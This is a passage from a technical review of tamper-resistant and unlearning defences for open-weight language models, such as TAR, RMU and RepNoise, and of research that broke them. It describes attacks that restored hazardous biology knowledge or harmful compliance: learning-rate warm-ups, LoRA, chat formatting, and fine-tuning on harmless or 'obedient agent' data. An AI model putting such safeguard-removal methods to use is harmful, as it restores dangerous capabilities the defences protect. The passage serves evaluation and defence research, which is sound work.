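Qi and colleagues found another weakness in the August checkpoint without changing any weights. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. Qi and colleagues instead put the questions into the chat format that Llama-3-8B-Instruct receives in ordinary use, with special markers around each turn of the conversation.

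The model now tended to reply in sentences, often without starting with an option's letter, so checking the next token no longer measured its choice fairly. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the option chosen in each reply, and counted replies with no identifiable choice as wrong. The August checkpoint scored above 45% whether GPT-4o or humans read the replies, compared with 24.0% in the standard test.

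That is higher than the 31.3% that Tamirisa and colleagues first reported as TAR's average after attack. The two figures come from different scoring methods, so the gap is approximate. Still, someone who downloaded the August checkpoint and used it as a chatbot could apparently have got more correct answers than the team's typical attack recovered.

Adding a special token that marks the beginning of a text, an even smaller change to the prompt, also had a large effect. Language models often receive this token, but the standard test leaves it out. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results with the token added, with and without the chat format. The scores, in percent, come from checking the next token, so they may understate what the models knew in the chat format.

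| Prompt | Undefended | August checkpoint | October checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Plain question, start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat format | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Chat format, start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

One extra token raised the August checkpoint's score by almost 16 points. The undefended model's score fell in the chat format, although its knowledge hadn't changed. That drop supports Qi and colleagues' decision to read the full replies.

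Tamirisa and colleagues released the October checkpoint after Qi and colleagues had finished testing the August one. Qi and colleagues describe that decision as independent of their tests. Tamirisa and colleagues had found biology material in their retain set, so they removed it and trained a new model. The October checkpoint stayed near 25% in the chat format, including when Qi and colleagues had people and GPT-4o read the replies.

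The location of the contamination may explain why the chat format mattered so much. Tamirisa and colleagues say in their repository that the contamination was in the instructions and replies in the retain set. TAR's training penalises any change in how the model handles retain-set text. If that text included conversations about biology, the training would have preserved biological knowledge in conversation while suppressing it in plain passages. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but it fits the scores of both checkpoints.

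### What TAR did to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues had mainly used MMLU to check how much general ability their knowledge-restricted models kept. Qi and colleagues ran MMLU and six other tests. Scores are in percent, except for MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10.

| Test | Undefended | August checkpoint | October checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
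| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench, conversation | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The October checkpoint lost about a sixth of the undefended model's MMLU score, over 60% of its HumanEval score and nearly all of its GSM8K score. MMLU is the only test in the table that a model can answer by ranking four letters. The others require writing, and Qi and colleagues found that the TAR models' writing often became incoherent. On an arithmetic problem about duck eggs, the October checkpoint began with the right number of eggs and then produced fragments of words and computer code.

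Even these scores present TAR favorably, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the start marker and reported the better result. With the marker, the October checkpoint scored 0.1% on GSM8K, 0.2% on BBH and 0.0% on HumanEval. The marker changed the undefended model's scores on those tests by less than four points, so the tests themselves were not unusually sensitive to it.

TAR also weakened the model's refusals, which this version wasn't meant to change. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, the undefended model complied with 22.2%, the August checkpoint with 58.3% and the October checkpoint with 32.2%. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 4.3%, 29.9% and 18.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its earlier safety training. A developer who used TAR to restrict knowledge of biology could therefore have released a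 model more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

For harmless biology, they had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that the answers would be of no use for weapons. They measured how fluent each reply was by its perplexity under GPT-2, a small older language model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the i-th of the reply's N tokens. Readable text usually has low perplexity, because another language model can predict much of it. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the August checkpoint and 16.4 for the October checkpoint. A perplexity of 16.4 is equivalent to a choice among about 16 equally likely options at each token. With the start marker added, the October checkpoint's average rose to 91.6.

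Perplexity is a rough measure because a reply that repeats itself can score well, and part of the October checkpoint's reply to "Define enzymes" was the same number over and over. But the sample replies leave little doubt about the problem. When asked what microbiology is, the model produced a string of code and word fragments in several languages.

The October release thus removed the chat-format weakness but made the model worse at discussing harmless biology, and both effects may have the same cause. The biology conversations that Tamirisa and colleagues removed from the retain set had probably helped preserve hazardous knowledge, and may also have kept the August checkpoint able to discuss harmless biology. The retain set still contained plain passages of harmless biology, but they evidently weren't enough to keep the model's answers readable.

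### What Tamirisa and colleagues corrected

In an appendix to the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the contaminated retain data and a fault in how a software library shuffled the attack data. Because of the shuffling fault, the test attacks presented their data only in orders that the simulated attackers had already used during TAR's training.

This fault affected the tests more seriously than a simple lack of randomness would have, because TAR's training adjusts the weights against particular sequences of batches, and the developers then tested the model with sequences it had already trained against. A defence could do well on such a test without resisting the same data in a new order. The simulated attacks in training lasted at most 64 steps, so any exact overlap was presumably limited to the beginning of each test attack, but TAR also had its largest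 effect there.

All the attacks in the revised list last 500 steps, instead of 1,000 or 5,000, and the number of biosecurity attacks has fallen from 28 to 26. Tamirisa and colleagues now run each attack with three seeds and report the average. They changed "thousands" of steps to "hundreds" in their claim. They had originally reported that an attacker's prediction error stayed high for all 1,000 steps of one long attack. In the corrected experiment, it stays high for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varies from run to run.

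The table compares the WMDP scores (in percent) after attack in the earlier and current versions. The undefended model's biosecurity score is 70.5% in both.

| Defence and domain | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 57.7 | 64.9 |
| TAR, biosecurity | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Adapted MLAC, biosecurity | 59.6 | 50.6 |
| Adapted SOPHON, biosecurity | 32.1 | 28.3 |
| TAR, chemical security | 27.6 | 27.1 |
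| TAR, cybersecurity | 29.5 | 28.6 |

In the corrected figures, attacks on TAR recovered an average of 22% of the undefended model's margin over guessing in biosecurity, up from 14% before the correction. The figure for RMU rose from 72% to 88%. TAR's advantage over RMU therefore grew from about 26 points of accuracy to about 30, even though its own result got worse.

It's hard to say how much of the change came from fixing the shuffling, because Tamirisa and colleagues also changed the checkpoint, the length of the attacks and the list of attacks. Two of the scores in the table rose and two fell, each by several points, so the new tests were not harder for every defence.

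The corrections also made the trade-off between tamper resistance and general accuracy look worse. In the earlier version, raising λ_TR, the weight on tamper resistance, from 1 to 4 lowered the biosecurity score after attack from 40.8% to 31.3%, where a lower score means more protection. In the current version, the same change lowers that score by only 4.7 points, from 39.9% to 35.2%, and lowers general accuracy by 7.8 points, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

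### How much of the claim is left

The corrected results still support the narrower claim that TAR's average against a varied list of 500-step attacks is far better than RMU's. That average could include a few attacks that succeeded, such as the two that use LoRA. Zhang also found some added resistance, and Qi and colleagues accept that TAR makes attacks less likely to succeed under certain fine-tuning settings.

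The revised list also omits the attack that worked most consistently for Qi and colleagues, which combined a long warm-up with a decay in the learning rate. None of the list's warm-ups lasts longer than 30 steps, though two of its attacks lower the learning rate and periodically reset it. The revised training doesn't simulate any LoRA attacks either, although Tamirisa and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that this would be an easy way to fix that weakness.

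Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for twice as many steps as the revised list allows, so they don't directly test the corrected claim. An attack of 500 steps with a 100-step warm-up would be a much better test. Based on Qi and colleagues' results, I expect it would succeed, but they don't establish that.

TAR's better scores in chemical security and cybersecurity come only from its developers' experiments, because outside testers have had no checkpoint to attack in either domain.

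## Why did resistance learned against simulated attackers not carry over to others?

Outside testers broke the published TAR model with attacks that differed from those simulated in its training in fairly ordinary ways, such as a slower start or the use of LoRA. One explanation is that TAR overfit. It may have learned to defeat features that its few simulated attackers shared, so an attack without those features gets through. There is good evidence for this, but it doesn't explain every failure, because some attacks that closely resembled the simulated ones also succeeded.

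### What the simulated attackers had in common

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples and then does worse on new ones. The examples are usually texts or images, but in TAR each one is an entire fine-tuning run by a simulated attacker, with its own data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and length. TAR's training objective is met when these runs fail, even if other runs would succeed.

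The table compares the six simulated attackers in biosecurity with the 26 attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' revised test list, and with the attack that worked most reliably for Qi and colleagues.

| Feature | Simulated in training | Revised test list | Qi and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Forget-set passages, other biology texts, or harmless text then forget-set passages | Forget-set passages, harmless biology, unseen hazardous biology, or a two-stage mix | Forget-set passages |
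| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW and three others | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate | 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁵ | The same, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Warm-up | None | None or 30 steps | 100 steps, with a decay afterwards |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 or 128 | 64 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or LoRA | All |
| Steps | 64 | 500 | 1,000 |

The six simulated attackers differ only in data and learning rate. The 26 test attacks are much more varied, and only two of them match a simulated attacker in everything but length. Some of that variety may not matter much, though, because four of the test attacks were probably weak. They use Adadelta or SGD at the same learning rates as AdamW, but Adadelta and SGD usually need much higher rates to change a large language model.

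Other differences also matter. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some attacks at learning rates outside the simulated range, which they attribute to the choice of attackers in training. Data order matters too, since the shuffling fault had let their first tests reuse data orders from training.

Resistance may also have failed to carry over because outside attackers used a different kind of training data. Qi and colleagues largely restored the biosecurity score by training on harmless text alone, which none of the simulated biosecurity attackers did. The chemical security and cybersecurity versions were trained against such an attacker, but outsiders can't test whether this helped because the checkpoints weren't published.

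### How TAR threw attacks off course

To find out why some attacks on the October checkpoint failed, Qi and colleagues recorded at each step the attacker's prediction error and the size of the gradient, which determines the direction of the update. In two of the original attacks, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the error rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model, so the rest of each attack had to start from broken weights.

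A longer warm-up makes these early updates smaller. If the learning rate rises in a straight line to a peak η over W steps, its value at step t is

η · t / W

Over the first ten steps, the learning rates add up to 10η without a warm-up, about 1.8η with a 30-step warm-up and 0.55η with a 100-step warm-up. With the 100-step warm-up, the spike largely disappeared and the error fell smoothly towards zero. Qi and colleagues also added a decay, but it began only after the warm-up, so it can't have prevented the early spike, though it may have helped the attack later.

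How the damage happens is less certain. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a gradient a thousand times larger doesn't produce an update a thousand times larger. The first updates could still move the weights in a bad direction at the full learning rate. The running estimate would also stay high for a while after a spike, making later updates too small to repair the damage quickly. Qi and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate these effects.

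Every simulated attacker in TAR's training begins at its full learning rate. A defence that wrecks the model in the first few steps of an attack therefore works against all six, and training doesn't reward resistance to attacks that start at a lower rate. This connects the spike to overfitting. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched from cross-entropy to entropy so that resistance would outlast a similar early spike. That worked within the 64 simulated steps, but the released model still had the spike.

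One of TAR's ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes, supports the idea that attacks were damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a version without Random Mapping, the initial safeguard. It scored 47.3% on WMDP biosecurity before any attack and 35.5% on average after attacks that fine-tuned it, mostly on biology text. If the attacks had only failed to teach the model anything, its score should have stayed about the same.

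(Random Mapping therefore matters mainly before an attack. The full method scored 28.1% at that point, but about the same as this version afterwards.)

### A similar failure in image classifiers

Researchers had seen something similar in defences for image classifiers. An attacker changes a picture too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. To find such changes, the attacker usually computes how the classifier's error depends on each pixel and follows that gradient. Some defences stop this search by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking, but they don't correct the classifier's weakness.

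Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making gradients useless to attackers. Some used operations with no proper gradient, some added randomness, and others repeated computations so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers replaced the missing gradients with approximations, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the calculation to give usable gradients. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, all within the limits that the defences' developers had set. Carlini later worked on the re-evaluation of TAR.

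*Obfuscated Gradients* lists several warning signs, two of which are cases where a weaker attack beats a stronger one. TAR's vulnerability to LoRA is a similar sign. Full fine-tuning can reach any weights that LoRA can, because LoRA's result, W₀ + BA, is another setting of the full matrix. So when LoRA succeeds and full fine-tuning fails, weights that would serve the attacker exist, but full fine-tuning did not find them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) likewise notes that successful attacks on masked classifiers still exist and are only harder to find.

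However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had started to treat the five warning signs from 2018 as a sufficient test. The signs don't cover every case of gradient masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still be masking its gradients.

The comparison with TAR is limited because the developers' claims differ. A classifier's developers claim that no small change will fool it, and masking leaves that claim false. TAR's developers claim only that removing the safeguard takes a lot of work, so making the attacker's search harder is a legitimate defense if the difficulty lasts, but in TAR's case it didn't.

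The image research also contains a more encouraging result. Athalye and colleagues judged that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, did not rely on masking. One such classifier still got 47% of its test images right under their attacks. Training against simulated attacks can therefore produce real resistance, at least in that setting. But its objective differs from TAR's. Adversarial training looks for

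min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ; θ) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, ℓ for its error, and δ for a change to image x within a fixed limit. The inner maximum means that the program searches for the most damaging change to each image, although it finds it only approximately. TAR instead minimises an average over six fixed attackers and never searches for the attack that would work best against the current model. Even adversarial training gives limited protection outside its own threat model. Athalye and colleagues note that classifiers trained only on one measure of distortion resist changes under other measures much less well.

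### Evidence that TAR did generalise

TAR's resistance lasts well beyond the length of its simulated attacks. In Tamirisa and colleagues' corrected experiment, the plateau lasted 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated attacks, and it appeared in all five data orders they tried. TAR trains directly for high entropy on hazardous text, and that property lasted about 200 steps in one long attack.

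They also trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps with data held back from training. With longer simulations, the attacker's error stayed high for longer, and at a higher level. A defence that had only memorised its simulated attacks should not improve so steadily against a much longer attack. But all four versions faced the same kind of attack, so the experiment shows that the resistance generalises to longer attacks and new data, but doesn't test whether it generalises to a different schedule or to LoRA.

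The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from a two-stage attack that combines harmless text with forget-set passages. It had broken earlier versions of TAR, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version to the training. They report what happens with and without this addition:

| Simulated attackers | Score after the two-stage attacks | Average after all 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 58.7% | 44.9% |
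| With the two-stage attack | 29.7% | 35.2% |

The two-stage attacks recovered 74% of the undefended model's margin over guessing when the defence had not been trained on them, and 10% when it had. A defence that had learned to resist fine-tuning in general would not have needed that training.

Yet the addition also helped against other attacks. Better resistance to the two two-stage attacks on the list accounts for only about 2.2 points of the 9.7-point fall in the overall average. Working back from the averages gives a fall from about 43.8% to 35.7% for the other 24 attacks. So a more varied set of simulated attackers seems to have improved resistance more widely.

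The simulated and tested versions of the attack may also differ more than their shared label suggests. The label implies that harmless text comes first, but according to an appendix, the test attacks use forget-set passages for the first 40% of steps. If the appendix is right, TAR produced resistance to one order by training on the other, which makes the result more impressive. But the comparison appears to use one trained model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

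A later test found much less resistance. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates and counted the steps until the WMDP biosecurity score passed 60%. Domenic Rosati had also led the RepNoise work. The figures below are averages over three seeds.

| Learning rate | Steps to break RMU | Steps to break TAR |
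|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Not broken; 55.8% after 510 steps | Not broken; 30.7% after 510 steps |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 40 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 76 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 23 | 66 |

TAR took two to three times as many steps to break as RMU, but far fewer than 500. The highest learning rate in the table lies between the two that TAR simulates, so an unfamiliar learning rate can't explain the failure at that setting. TAR's developers published models based on the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so this is evidence about the method rather than their checkpoint. The two groups' attacks may also have differed in ways that matter. Still, the result makes it harder to treat resistance to 500 steps of attack as a general property of TAR.

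### Would more varied simulations solve it?

The two-stage experiment suggests that training against more simulated attackers would help, but the number of possible attacks makes this difficult. The revised test list alone includes four optimisers, three learning rates, three schedules, three batch sizes, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. That makes 216 combinations, or 864 with the four kinds of data. TAR makes 750 updates with one simulated attacker each, so it uses each of its six attackers about 125 times. With 864 attackers, it would never use some of them.

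A defence doesn't need to see every combination if resistance to one carries over to others, but some attacks are too long for the simulation. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, so one with a 100-step warm-up would end when the learning rate had reached only 64% of its peak. Simulating all 1,000 steps of Qi and colleagues' attack in every update would take 750,000 steps of fine-tuning instead of 48,000. Variety alone may not be enough either, since a long attack partly overcame SOPHON even though its simulations varied the learning rate and batch size.

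*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that largely avoids these repeated simulations. The method fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model in a single short run on text from the forbidden subject and identifies the internal units whose inputs rise most. It then trains the original model to keep those inputs strongly negative on forbidden text.

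These units are gates that apply a function φ to their input u. The gradient for a gate's weights is

c · φ′(u) · h

where h is the activation entering that part of the network, c collects the other factors, and φ′(u) is the slope of φ. For strongly negative u the slope is close to zero, so fine-tuning should barely change these weights. TAR's released model produced very large gradients, whereas this method tries to make them small.

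The reduction was modest, with the average slope at the selected gates falling by about 23% on text from the attacker's data. In the WMDP test, the attacker fine-tuned all of Zephyr-7B's weights for up to 150 steps at a low learning rate. The biosecurity score was 34.1% after 125 steps, but RMU stayed at 34.8% under the same attack. Łucki and colleagues had raised the score of the published RMU version of Zephyr to 62.4% in 15 steps, so this attack was probably too weak to be much of a test of either defence. Li, Wang and colleagues also concede that their comparison in another experiment doesn't establish uniformly slower learning. Their main comparison covers eight methods, but TAR isn't one of them.

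### A theoretical limit on slowing the attacker

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ask how far any defence can slow fine-tuning once an attacker knows how it works. They start from a standard result about optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps. Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the lowest point, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Sharper curvature forces an attacker to take smaller steps, and by this formula four times the curvature means roughly twice as many steps. Real language models don't have bowl-shaped losses, but the paper gives a weaker result for other smooth losses that also depends on L.

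A defender could start the attacker in a region from which training can't escape, but such regions are rare and hard to find. Moving θ₀ far from θ* is also difficult, because a pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on most tasks. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore focus on increasing the curvature.

SpecDef replaces a weight matrix W with two matrices, C and W′, whose product CW′ equals W. The model's output stays the same, but W′ stretches some inputs by a large factor, such as 10,000, which sharpens the curvature. With a factor of 10,000, every relearning attack with AdamW on a Llama model made the model collapse, at all five learning rates. SpecDef's developers acknowledge that anyone can undo the defense by multiplying C by W′ to recover W.

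A defender might hide the change better, but their main theorem says this would help only so much. Let M be the largest amount by which any weight matrix stretches an input, and let n be the number of layers. By splitting each layer into k layers, an attacker can reduce M to

M^(1/k)

at the cost of at most (k − 1)n extra layers. If M is 10,000 and k is 4, the maximum stretch falls to 10 and the model has about four times as many layers. That makes the attack more expensive, but still far cheaper than training a new model from scratch.

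Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that any method that works by maximising an attacker's training time is open to this attack, which goes somewhat further than the theorem. A companion proof shows that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, but it assumes a simplified network and a defence that slows training on all data, whereas TAR is supposed to block learning on hazardous text while leaving other fine-tuning possible. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also dismiss ways of lengthening training other than raising curvature, based on earlier research and not a proof that they must fail.

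The theorem suggests that a defence can make fine-tuning look nearly impossible under every ordinary optimiser and still fail against someone who restructures the model first. TAR's six simulated attackers never do this, since they only run AdamW on the model as released. The theorem doesn't prove, however, that TAR or a version with more varied simulations must fail.

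## Was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

A defence can slow an attacker and still leave everything the model knew in its weights. Removing the knowledge would protect better, because an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model again. RMU did not remove it, since Łucki and colleagues restored most of the biosecurity score with ten harmless biology texts. Similar tests suggest that RepNoise, TAR and several other methods also left most of the knowledge in place, although the evidence on TAR is less clear-cut.

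Deeb and Roger (2024) concede in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that safety may not strictly require removal, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach would also be fairly safe. But researchers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach, as the developers of RepNoise and TAR both did.

### The argument and its premises

Qi and colleagues argue that if a model regains its ability in a subject after training on data with no information about that subject, the knowledge was still in its weights.

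Recovering an ability through further training shows that the knowledge was only hidden if three conditions hold. The training data must not state the relevant knowledge or allow the model to infer it. The test must measure knowledge of the subject rather than, say, willingness to answer. And a model that never had the knowledge must not improve by a similar amount from the same training. Even if all three hold, failing to recover the ability doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the attack may have been too weak to bring it out.

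Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. U has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the answer had been 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would look the same apart from chance variation. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Checking the definition directly would require training models on alternative histories, so researchers attack the unlearned model and use its accuracy afterward as a rough substitute.

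### RepNoise after 100 harmless examples

RepNoise's developers attacked it with harmful questions and answers. Those attacks are a poor guide to what was in the weights beforehand. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the attack data, so a high score could come from answers the model had just learned.

Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the published checkpoint on two sets of 100 examples, neither of which contained a harmful request. One set trained the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers by agreeing. The other came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They trained for 25 passes over each set at batch size 64, or about 50 steps. In both cases the model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions.

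The Alpaca examples came from an earlier study, which had selected them for their effect on safety training by comparing the model's internal representations of different examples. A random hundred might do less damage. That difference matters to an honest user who fine-tunes the model on ordinary data, but much less to the argument about removal, since the selected examples still contain no harmful instructions.

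It is harder to tell what came back, because the tests score how harmful an answer is, not whether it is correct. The first set of examples also directly trains the model to comply. Once trained this way, a model with ordinary general knowledge could probably write many of the answers that count as harmful. The result is strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise removed the ability to produce harmful text, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular hazardous fact survived.

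Deeb and Roger ran a different test on a RepNoise model supplied by its developers. They divided the data used in the defence into parts with little shared information, trained the model on some parts and tested it on another. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they got the defended model to about the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning.

### TAR after training on its retain set

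Qi and colleagues had also largely restored TAR's biosecurity score by training the October checkpoint on the plain biology passages in its retain set. This worked with both TAR's own training code and the standard Hugging Face program.

Qi and colleagues describe this data as irrelevant to bioweapons, but that premise is more doubtful here than it was for RepNoise. The contamination in TAR's first retain set can't explain the result, because it was in the instructions and replies, which they left out of this attack.

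The passages the attack did use are still all about biology. A language model sorted them by whether they covered cellular biology, not by whether they would help with a WMDP question. Some useful passages could have ended up in the retain set because they were mislabelled or came from another branch of biology. The attack also trained on 64,000 examples, or about one and a half passes through 42,426 passages, and that much text might have taught the attacked model something.

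It still seems unlikely that the passages taught the model most of what WMDP tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned the subject from an enormous body of text, and the attack recovered most of the score using passages chosen to exclude that subject. Training on general web pages, which Doshi and Stickland used against RMU, would be a cleaner test of the October checkpoint. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned the hazardous material would be better still.

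### Recovering some facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger found a way to fine-tune a model on data from the forgotten subject without teaching it the answers to the test. They had a model unlearn a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If unlearning only suppressed the model's use of this kind of knowledge, training on some facts may undo the suppression for all of them. The training won't help if the facts are gone, because the year Pac-Man came out reveals almost nothing about when Juan Carlos became king of Spain.

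They used four datasets:

- Years contains events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- The MMLU dataset groups that test's subjects into broad categories with little in common, so that the model trains on some categories and takes the test on another.
- WMDP-Deduped is a reduced version of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions and anything that looked like a near-duplicate, which left 785 of 3,260.
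- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth. No model knows these facts, so Deeb and Roger had to teach them by fine-tuning first.

Each fifth contained 157 questions, so the attacker trained on 628. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU; gradient difference, which raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set; and training the model on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

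Practice with multiple-choice questions could raise the score by itself, so Deeb and Roger also gave the original model the same fine-tuning and compared the two:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy of the original model after the same attack)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On Years, accuracy on the forgotten facts still returned to a high level after RMU had cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

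The recovery rate makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because it doesn't subtract the 25% that guessing yields. If the original model had a hypothetical score of 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. The margin over guessing would then be 81% of the original model's, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could distinguish hidden facts from missing ones. They took a model that had never been trained on the invented birthdays and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They then built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held the information. Unlearning lowered accuracy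 on those birthdays to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

### Facts that are less independent than they look

In the birthday experiments, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have removed most of the birthdays. The recovery rate for these two methods was below 35%, and guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model got nearly everything right. RMU again did not remove most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to reverse than facts from pretraining.

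An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that the attack recovered the birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names matter so much, but the correction shows how much the result can depend on small flaws in the data.

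Real facts are harder to separate than invented ones. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies facts that follow from other facts, such as family relationships, and finds that removing one can require removing more than ten others. A model that answers correctly after an attack may therefore have deduced the answer from related facts rather than recalled it. This is a bigger problem for biosecurity, where one mechanism may bear on many questions, than for the dates of unconnected events. Deeb and Roger say that their method can't test skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

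Their result on birthdays also gives a reason to doubt some claims of success. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that several unlearning methods hide knowledge and presents one meant to erase it. It reports that the new method withstands retraining on two datasets. One of them, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors, so researchers first have to teach the model the facts. If facts taught this way are unusually easy to remove, good results on TOFU may not carry over to what a model learned in pretraining.

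Multiple-choice scores also don't show whether a model can write a usable answer. *RepSelect* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, measures the probability that the model gives to a written answer after relearning. On one dataset, this probability fell by 13% per token, and over a 50-token answer the reductions compound:

0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

The answer keeps only about a thousandth of its original probability. But this measure can overstate how much knowledge was removed. A modest drop at each token compounds into a very large drop for the whole answer, and the model might still give the same information in different words.

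### How fast would a model learn it for the first time?

Many researchers measure how many steps an unlearned model needs to relearn a subject. Deeb and Roger object that the number means little without a baseline. If the model's score recovers after 100 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden, or the subject may be quick to learn. A defence such as TAR can also slow fine-tuning without removing any knowledge.

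In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) supplied the baseline by training small models from scratch. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, aiming to remove Korean, and a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that never saw the unwanted material.

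They then trained the model that knew Korean to imitate the oracle. Imitation here means making the student's predictions p_S match the teacher's predictions p_T by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_T(i) ln [p_T(i) / p_S(i)]

The sum is over all possible next tokens i, and it is zero when the two sets of predictions are the same. Training brought the sum close to zero on both English and Korean text, so the student behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean.

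When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the student learned it much faster than the oracle. A second student, which imitated the same oracle but started from random weights, learned at about the oracle's speed. The two students had nearly the same outputs, so the difference must lie in what the first one had kept in its weights. An unlearned model's answers can therefore perfectly match those of a model that never had the knowledge, while its weights still contain most of what an attacker needs.

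### Training a new network on the old one's answers

One possible remedy is to train a student with random weights to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model, its teacher. This is called distillation, and AI companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The student can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal. If the teacher has unlearned a subject well enough to reveal nothing about it, the student should not acquire any knowledge of it that remains in the teacher's weights.

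Lee and colleagues distilled models unlearned with RMU and two other methods into student models. They attacked the students for 500 steps at ten learning rates and used the most successful rate at each point. The students relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher had unlearned less. The arithmetic model treated with RMU could still do 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, against 1.3% for the best method, and its student resisted relearning less well.

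Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation from the undamaged copy. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about all of it. But a developer has to pay this cost on top of the original training, unless they were going to distil the model anyway.

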